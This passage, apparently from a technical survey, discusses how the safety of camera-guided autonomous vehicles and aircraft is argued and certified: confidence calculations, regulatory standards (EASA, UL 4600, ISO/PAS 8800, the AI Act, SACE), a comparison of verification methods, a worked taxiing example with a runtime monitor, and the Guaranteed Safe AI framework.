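Each step of the argument also needs its own justification. The assessor has to state how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how likely it is if the premise is false. Leaving uncertainty aside, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the list of ODD conditions is complete. If it is complete, the safety claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and if not, 50 per cent. The combined figure is

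0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93 per cent

This at least exposes the 50 per cent, which is little more than a guess, so that others can dispute it.

The method can still understate uncertainty if an assessor counts the same evidence twice. Suppose two reports each describe ten clean test runs. Each report alone leaves an uncertainty of 0.17, and combining them as independent evidence reduces it to 0.09. If both reports describe the same ten runs, the uncertainty should stay at 0.17. Herd and colleagues provide a separate rule for dependent evidence, but the assessor has to know when to use it.

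The result also depends on what counts as a piece of evidence. Someone might enter the low-sun test as 288 images for the network and 12 against, which gives a belief of 0.95. But if the claim is that the network misses at most 2.5 per cent of images, the test is evidence against it, because the measured rate is 4 per cent. The three numbers are therefore most useful for comparing parts of one argument and finding the weakest, and are a poor basis for accepting any case above a certain score. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same logic to systems in operation, where confidence should change as new data arrive.

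### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tried to automate part of the review process because it is slow and tedious. They turned established review criteria into logical rules, used the rules to write prompts, and had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and often gave advice too general to act on. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. Newer models may do better, but the same ratings would not show whether they can be trusted, because a review can be coherent and informative and still miss a serious flaw. It would be more useful to plant known flaws in a case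 and count how many the model finds.

A language model is better suited to checking that every goal has evidence, or that two sections define the ODD in the same way, than to judging whether 299 runs represent the roads on which the car will drive. The checks require only the text, but the judgement requires knowledge that may not be in the document. Developers have also begun to use language models to write assurance cases. If the same model writes and reviews a case, the review may repeat the draft's mistakes, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

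## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

An assessor who understands every step of a safety case must still decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Laws and standards partly determine this. Developers need to know how strong a guarantee each law or standard requires, what must be explained and to whom, and when a model or simulation counts as evidence. As of October 2026, some of the most relevant documents are still drafts.

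### EASA and learning assurance

A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what the agency expects of machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). An aircraft that taxis with nobody on board would belong to Level 3, advanced automation. EASA (2026) first covered that level in its proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

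The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions, such as *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). EASA is also preparing general rules, and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them in September, and that a second proposal will follow. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02, so the objectives in that issue are the best available guide to the final rules.

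Every line of conventional aviation software must be traceable to written requirements, and testers measure how much of the code their tests exercise. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this measure is useless for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on new data.

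One objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform on new data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. If a network makes errors on a share Ê of n independent test images, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate E satisfies

E ≤ Ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

TaxiNet put the aircraft's position in the wrong bin in 38 per cent of 11,108 images. If the test images were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on new images from the same conditions is at most 39.2 per cent. This bound is close to the measured rate, but only an analysis of the closed loop can show whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Applicants also have to choose suitable performance measures and justify them.

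EASA also wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, in which the applicant divides the range of conditions into small boxes (hypercubes) and checks the data and the model's stability in each. Six conditions with ten intervals each give a million boxes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate in one box is below 1 per cent takes 299 images with no misses, so showing it separately for every box would take about 300 million. In practice, an applicant has to argue that some boxes represent conditions that cannot occur together, or that the model behaves alike in neighbouring boxes.

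No finite test set can establish correctness for every input in a large input space, so *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives. But this doesn't imply that EASA requires a formal proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet LM-04 with a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, and describe formal methods for neural networks as one of several techniques that EASA is still exploring. The example of formal verification in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* is a set of ten properties proved for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Engineers could write down what the outputs should be because those networks receive a few measured quantities instead of an image.

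For now, aviation regulation also limits how much may depend on machine learning. Standards grade software and hardware items from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine-learned parts that include level A or B items, and will accept only networks trained before deployment on labelled examples. A camera-based landing system with no independent backup would probably be graded A or B, and so be excluded however good its proof.

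### What EASA wants explained, and which models it trusts

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development explainability is for engineers and auditors, who have to trace and justify the model's behaviour. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who have to interpret an output in time to act on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list heat maps, rules extracted from a network and simpler network designs as possible ways to achieve explainability.

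A perception contract could contribute to development explainability, since it specifies which errors the aircraft can tolerate in each state. It would be little help to a pilot who has two seconds to decide whether to take over. An alert that the runway image is unreliable may be enough for the pilot, and EASA asks only that the level of explanation suit the safety and operational context. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, the developer has to add other safety measures. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists such risk mitigation as one of the four building blocks of EASA's approach. The runtime monitors described earlier are an obvious candidate for this.

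According to EASA, an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its purpose, if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This position affects several methods in earlier sections. For example, a learned camera model used to prove that an aircraft stays on the runway seems to be the second kind of tool, because the proof relies on every image the model generates. None of the studies of such models attempted anything like qualification.

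The network can also change after the proof is complete, because engineers often train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's smaller ones. Objective LM-06 requires them to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the converted one. A proof about a simpler substitute, like the one in the colour braking benchmark, is even less direct evidence about the network the aircraft would carry.

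### The joint standard and an American approval

Industry is writing a standard on how to show that a system meets EASA's objectives. The American body SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A gap analysis for reinforcement learning and a collection of use cases should follow in June 2027. Until the standard is published, each applicant has to negotiate its methods with the authority.

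The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what evidence to accept project by project. Its best-documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this evidence would satisfy existing rules. A Collins employee co-wrote the account of this case with two others.

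This case was much easier than vision-based control for two reasons. The function is at level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can in principle find the right answer for any input by running that algorithm. No such reference exists for a camera image, so the approval is weak evidence of what the FAA would accept for TaxiNet.

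### Road vehicles

Standards for road vehicles rely more heavily on the safety case. UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, whose third edition appeared in March 2023. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of hazards, design issues and types of evidence that the case must address. The developer must justify the tools and simulations behind the evidence, and choose indicators that would show during operation if a claim was false. An assessor independent of the development team checks the result. UL 4600 sets no acceptable accident rate and leaves the choice of proof or testing to the developer.

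ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a neural network failing to detect a pedestrian. It requires developers to justify the AI system's safety with an assurance argument that covers its data as well as its performance, but it does not set an acceptable error rate.

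Governments are also preparing a global regulation on automated driving. A United Nations working party agreed on a draft in January 2026, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it in June. The draft requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the approval authority or a technical service working for it checks the safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

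The draft's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the average driver used in the fleet comparisons, but it is hard to quantify because there are no separate crash rates for such drivers. The EU's existing rules for automated driving systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, suggest an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation and let manufacturers use other measures. By the formula for clean runs, demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

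A manufacturer will therefore need simulation, and the same EU rules require an assessment of the simulation's credibility, including comparisons with physical tests. In the small indoor car tests described earlier, such comparisons would have shown that the simulator matched the real cameras and lidar poorly. But a manufacturer can compare only a sample of scenarios, and someone still has to judge whether the simulation is also accurate for scenarios too dangerous to stage.

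### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a robotaxi company but not its passengers. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it and, where applicable, describe features that help to explain the output. A provider could meet much of this duty with a clear account of the ODD and test results for each condition.

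Article 13 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft that fall under their own EU approval laws. The Act amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new technical rules. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* set EASA's ethics-based assessment beside four articles of the Act, including Article 13. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet these duties through their usual approval process, possibly in a different form.

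*Regulation 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, also amended the Act to delay the duties for high-risk systems. According to IntuitionLabs, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. For cars and aircraft, the timetable of their own technical rules matters more.

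### SACE as a procedure

Most of these documents require an argument without explaining how to develop one. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide a procedure with eight stages and 31 activities. The University of York issued version 1.1 on 27 July 2026, with most of the changes in the final stage, on verification. Each stage ends with a piece of the safety case. For the lane-keeping car, the procedure might run as follows:

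1. Define the operating context. The team states what the car does by itself, sets limits such as dry, marked roads, and describes the scenarios it will meet. It also has to argue that this description is adequate.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios. The team examines the car's interactions and decisions, and finds, for example, that it could steer towards the lane edge if glare makes the network report the wrong side for several frames.
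3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the car must behave to keep these hazards under control. Staying within 2 metres of the lane centre could be one of its rules.
4. Derive safety requirements from the concept. One might limit how often a run contains a percept outside the set that M allows.
5. Design the system and justify the design. The team could decide here whether to rely on the camera alone or add a second sensor.
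6. Look for hazardous failures that the design itself could introduce, such as a delay between the camera and the controller, and define countermeasures.
7. Deal with operation outside the context. The car has to recognise that it has started to rain, hand over control safely and have a minimum-risk strategy in case the driver does not respond.
8. Verify the system. The team chooses a verification strategy, justifies each activity, carries it out and adds the results to the argument.

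The argument covers every level of the design, from the whole car down to its subsystems. At each level, the team must show directly that the system meets a requirement, pass the requirement down to the next level, or do both. For example, the lane-keeping requirement becomes a requirement on the controller, which a proof can support, and another on perception, which needs data. SACE stops at the subsystems and refers developers to AMLAS, separate guidance from York, for the machine-learned components.

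The small assurance case for lane keeping covered the car only while the function was on. Stage 7 of SACE addresses this gap. The top claim in SACE covers the system's whole operational life, so the developer also has to show that the car is safe outside the defined context and during the transition.

Hawkins and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", so an argument that its readers cannot follow does not qualify. They do not require an explanation of each decision the network makes. They leave "sufficiently safe" undefined because its meaning depends on ethics, the law and the public's tolerance of risk. The developer has to supply an acceptable definition, and a team could complete all 31 activities in the process with a target that is too weak.

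The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, lists objectives instead of prescribing a procedure. One objective is that the system tolerates inputs inconsistent with those used in training. The Club expects developers to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or to argue why a superficial treatment is enough for their application (SCSC, 2022). It deliberately uses words such as "appropriate", and users have to justify how they interpret them. The Club does not yet regard the objectives as proven in use. They are most helpful as a check for missing topics. Hawkins and colleagues recommend reading them alongside SACE.

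### Proof, tests and explanation compared

| Document | Strength of guarantee | Who must receive an explanation | Models and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Generalisation bounds and evidence across the ODD | Engineers, auditors and end users | Qualify AI-based tools unless their output is independently verified |
| UL 4600 | No fixed figure | Independent assessor | Developer justifies them |
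| Draft UN regulation | Comparable to a competent, careful driver | Approval authority, where one exists | Supplement track and road tests |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No fixed figure | Deployers | No specific rule |
| SACE 1.1 | "Sufficiently safe", defined elsewhere | Readers of the safety case | Developer justifies them at Stage 8 |

None of these documents requires formal proof. The clearest way to get credit for a proof is in conventional software, where DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some tests. An engineer could use DO-333 for the controller in a vision-based system, but it would not cover the neural network or the match between M and the camera. For those parts, a proof is one piece of evidence that the developer has to defend.

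Test evidence was enough for the cruising-altitude network, where a wrong answer has minor consequences. Under the documents, tests of functions that steer a vehicle should form part of a wider argument about hazards, operating conditions and what happens when perception fails. That argument has to be explained to an assessor wherever a safety case is compulsory. Only EASA's guidance and the AI Act explicitly require the system's outputs to be explained to its users.

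This leaves assessors to make many of the difficult judgements, such as whether the boxes in an ODD are small enough, whether a simulator resembles the road closely enough, and how independent 299 test runs were. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. A developer can reduce that risk by discussing the criteria with the authority before collecting most of the data. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical meetings to avoid surprises late in certification.

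## Comparing the methods and choosing among them

Standards leave most of the choice of method to the developer. The table below compares the options. Its figures for data and computing time come from the studies described earlier and show only the rough scale of the work, because the studies used different tasks and computers.

| Method | Guarantee, and its condition | What a reader must understand | What it leaves out | Data and computation |
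|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the real system | Failure rate below a limit, if future conditions match the test | A count and one formula | Untested conditions | 299 clean runs for 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 |
| Falsification | None, but one failure disproves a universal claim about the simulated system | The failing run | Differences between simulator and reality | Thousands of simulated runs |
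| Perception contract | Safe while every percept stays in the allowed set | 280 to 1,120 numbers, or small decision trees | Percepts outside the set | 300 images and about ten seconds per cell |
| Learned camera model | Safe for every image the model can generate | The range of the latents | Scenes the model cannot generate | 10,000 images or more, 50 to 4,000 hours |
| Error table and Markov chain | Probability of failure, if error rates hold and errors are independent | 34 numbers, plus the chain | Errors that persist | 11,108 images, under a second |
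| Interval model | Lower limit on the probability of success, if every tile fits | A range for each error in each tile | Errors that persist | About 100,000 images |
| Conformal bounds with reachability | A new run stays in the computed set with a chosen probability, if it resembles the calibration runs | About 13 numbers for seven regions | The size of errors beyond the bound | 139 runs per region for a 95% claim, 50 to 340 hours |
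| Monitor with a simple fallback | Safe whatever the network reports, if the monitor's inputs and the fallback are reliable | A short formula or set of rules | The cost of unnecessary stops | No images, under two minutes |

### A choice for an aircraft that taxis by camera

Suppose an airport plans a first trial of an aircraft that taxis using a camera, with a pilot on board who can take over. The taxiway is straight and dry, and its edge is 8 metres from the centre line. Each run lasts 30 seconds at 5 metres per second. The developer needs to show, with 95 per cent confidence for each claim, that the aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than one run in 1,000 and that it completes at least nine runs in ten without stopping. The second claim is necessary because an aircraft that never moves would satisfy the first.

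Several methods cannot support these claims. Falsification does not give a failure rate. A proof that uses a learned camera model covers only the images that the model generates. A perception contract would soon stop applying, because TaxiNet misjudges the heading so often. For the same reason, a conformal bound for a 99.9 per cent claim would probably be too large to be useful.

Driving the real aircraft could support the first claim, since 2,995 runs take only about 25 hours. But according to the error tables, TaxiNet has a 7 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within nine moves, so the test would probably fail early. The developer would also have to repeat the test for every new version of the network. Combining a runtime check, a probabilistic estimate and a conformance test needs less repetition.

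The runtime check makes the first claim independent of the camera. The check cannot rely on dead reckoning. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which describes a safety filter for a similar aircraft, allows for disturbances of up to 2 centimetres sideways and 0.01 radians in heading every tenth of a second. If these disturbances all pushed the same way, dead reckoning could misplace the aircraft by 8 metres in just over five seconds. Rejecting doubtful images would not be enough either. When an aircraft is at the far left, the network places it correctly in only 30 per cent of the images that pass the guard of Păsăreanu and colleagues, compared with 25 per cent without the guard.

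The monitor therefore needs a second source of position, such as satellite navigation. Suppose this is accurate to 1 metre, a separate sensor measures the heading error θ, and the aircraft brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. With a delay of a tenth of a second, it travels 8.8 metres before it stops. If it is pointing outward and holds its heading while braking, the monitor has to apply the brakes when the measured distance y from the centre line satisfies

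|y| + 8.8 × sin|θ| + 1 ≥ 8

It brakes at a reading of 5.5 metres when the heading error is 10 degrees, and at about 2 metres when the error is 35 degrees. If the sensors and brakes perform as assumed, the aircraft stays on the taxiway regardless of the camera network's output.

The probabilistic estimate helps the developer judge whether the second claim is realistic. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the tables of Watson and colleagues give a 55 per cent chance of failure over 40 moves in the dark and 3 per cent in bright light, though the 3 per cent is only a rough guide. The monitor would stop most of the aircraft that would fail, and some that would have recovered. Completing nine runs in ten therefore looks possible in bright light but not in the dark, so the developer can exclude darkness from the ODD before the aircraft moves.

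The conformance test provides the evidence for both claims. The first claim needs 2,995 runs in which the sensors and brakes always perform as assumed. These runs can come from other aircraft with the same equipment during ordinary taxiing with a pilot steering, and the results remain valid when the developer retrains the network. For the second claim, 100 runs by camera in bright light are enough if the aircraft stops in no more than four of them. Each new network needs only this second test, which takes 50 minutes.

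Some risks remain. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a taxiing network that mistook a runway marking for the centre line. Whether the aircraft stayed on the runway depended heavily on how far along the runway it started. An error table sorted by distance from the centre line and heading averages the errors at such places with those elsewhere, so the 100 runs have to cover the whole taxiway. The argument also leaves out the danger a stopped aircraft poses to others. A limit of one excursion in 1,000 runs is acceptable only because of the pilot. At 20 runs a day, it allows an excursion about every seven weeks. A limit of one in a million would require about three million runs to check the sensors and brakes, or a different argument.

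### Combinations in 11 case studies

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 projects, including a firefighting drone and a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison came out of a workshop in June 2024. Nearly all the listed participants work at universities or research institutes, so the comparison reflects how research teams work more than how manufacturers do.

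Eight of the 11 projects list simulation among their techniques. Four list runtime verification, all of them alongside simulation. Only one lists verification of a neural network, and only one lists conformance testing. None lists a statistical estimate of perception errors, which is less surprising because machine learning is "not central" to eight of the projects.

The project most like the taxiing aircraft concerns an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable by sonar. Its team verified the network that interprets the sonar images, analysed parts of the closed loop and computed reachable sets during operation. They also added runtime monitors and organised the evidence in a GSN argument. Dealing with an uncertain and only partly visible environment remains an open problem.

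Two other projects show what a second method can add. In the first, a team formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Their runtime monitors detected faults the team had deliberately introduced, and physical tests exposed limitations in hardware that had appeared to meet its requirements in simulation. In the second, a team working on a robot that helps a person assemble a table used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and corrected the models and requirements of one method with the results of another.

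Farrell and colleagues say that combining such results into one level of confidence is an open problem. They also question whether different techniques applied to the same system always verify the same property. The taxiing argument partly avoids this difficulty because both its claims are about whole runs, whereas a proof about a controller and a satisfactory simulation have no such common unit.

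### Which conflicts engineering can reduce

Some conflicts between safety, intelligibility and precision follow from definitions. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates the states from which an aircraft is guaranteed to stay within 10 metres of the centre line, and repeats the calculation for a growing share of the network's errors. Including more errors can never enlarge the guaranteed region, because every unsafe run remains possible. Simplifying a perception model by using one set for two cells has a similar effect, because that set must contain the sets of both cells.

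The size of the loss depends on the network's errors as well as on these definitions. If the errors are small, a small set can contain nearly all of them, and the proof loses little. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. Better training reduces the first, and a better network design reduces the second. The third arises when the data do not determine a single right answer, as when two places on a featureless taxiway look the same. Training cannot remove this part, but better data can reduce it, and a second sensor may help.

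A better controller can also strengthen the guarantee without excluding any perception errors from the model. The study of the 10-metre limit proposes choosing the controller's settings to maximise the guaranteed region or the safety margin.

Better descriptions can make a model shorter without making it less accurate. Hsieh and colleagues suggest exploiting symmetry. If a network made mirror-image errors on the two sides of a lane, engineers could describe 80 cells instead of 160 and reflect them. They would have to check for this symmetry first. A mirrored model of TaxiNet would be wrong, because the network identifies the far-right position correctly in 36 per cent of images and the far-left position in only 25 per cent. Physical latents, such as the sun's altitude, make the scope of a proof easier to understand without weakening the proof.

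Other apparent gains reduce how much the aircraft can be used. Narrowing the operational design domain leaves the operator fewer hours of use, and the taxiing monitor causes unnecessary stops. A comparison limited to the three axes would favour an aircraft that seldom moves, because the axes do not measure either effect.

### Comparing without a common scale

Even where two qualities really conflict, nobody can say how much of one is worth a given amount of the other, because they are measured differently. Coverage is a share of images, a safety guarantee is often a probability per run, and confidence describes the sample. Intelligibility has no accepted unit. Regional error bounds take 13 numbers and TaxiNet's tables take 34, but the bounds are not necessarily nearly three times as easy to understand, and experiments have shown that people misjudge even short formulas.

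At the workshop, a group scored the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk, complexity of perception and how quickly a person would have to take over. They propose scoring verification techniques in the same way and looking for a technique whose profile matches the system's. Farrell and colleagues call the scores subjective and list standardised scoring rubrics as a near-term goal, meaning within ten years.

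Any overall ranking of the methods is therefore partly a matter of judgement. An engineer can avoid most of the arbitrariness by comparing only the methods that support at least the required claim, as in the taxiing example. Two competent engineers may still prefer different methods, for instance because one has many recorded runs and the other has a fast computer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) maps similar choices for AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Its approach has three components. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must hold, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

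| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only implicit assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests of a property |
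| 4 | Formally verified abstractions of physics | Logic with learned components | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the claim covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Would cover every input if run forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
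| 8 | – | – | Known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound limit on the probability of failure, including proof |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Grading each component separately shows weaknesses that a single score would hide. The taxiing proof with a learned camera, for example, probably has a level 9 verifier and a level 3 specification, but its camera model is only at level 1. In the worked example, the monitor's treatment of the camera is at level 5, because its guarantee holds whatever the camera network outputs. The rest of that argument still needs models of the brakes and the position sensor.

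Intelligibility has no separate grade, but some levels require it. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues regard level 9 as sufficient because people can trust a proof checker of a few hundred lines without reading the proof. People would still have to understand the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI's own decision rule. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. For a taxiing aircraft, however, the decision rule is simpler than the world model, because the steering rule fits on one line and the model would have to describe how every taxiway looks, which nobody can write down.

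### Extending the guarantees to general-purpose AI

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved within it holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound can be very low. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it is about 37 per cent.

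They also reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems too quick, because a planner needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm, and people may be unable to read the AI's model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a conflict between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour. They propose allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person, just as M allows a set of percepts. This has the same drawback, because a set wide enough to include everything a person might do would leave few actions provably safe.

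Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the resulting guarantee may still be weak.

Some safety requirements are also hard to specify. "Never give harmful advice" has no boundary as clear as the edge of a taxiway, and a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, and that AI could help to propose and criticise specifications. They also recommend specifying the whole system instead of its components, which works for vehicles but helps less with a chatbot.

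*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues on mathematical grounds that no algorithm can decide infallibly, completely and tractably whether a general AI satisfies a safety property. It relies partly on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a useful verifier does not have to decide every case. The grid analyses for taxiing return either "safe" or "unknown", and an operator can refuse to deploy anything labelled "unknown". How practical this is depends on how many useful systems would remain.

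The amount of computing required suggests that few would be at present. Akinwande and colleagues describe how the original taxiing proof divided a state of two numbers into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384. A state of six numbers at the same resolution would need about 4.4 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to automate much of the work of proof with AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

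Researchers also disagree about which parts of an AI can have such guarantees. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a provable world model must be built from symbolic AI or conventional software, not neural networks, and must cover social and mental life as well as physics. Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother. TaxiNet has the same division between its controller and its camera network.

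The Singapore document lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and describes formally guaranteed world models as still hard to construct. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues expected the first successes in narrower tasks, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also made a fairly modest proposal for self-driving cars, with rules for stated scenarios, monitors that check whether the car is still in one of them, and a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety rules when it is not.
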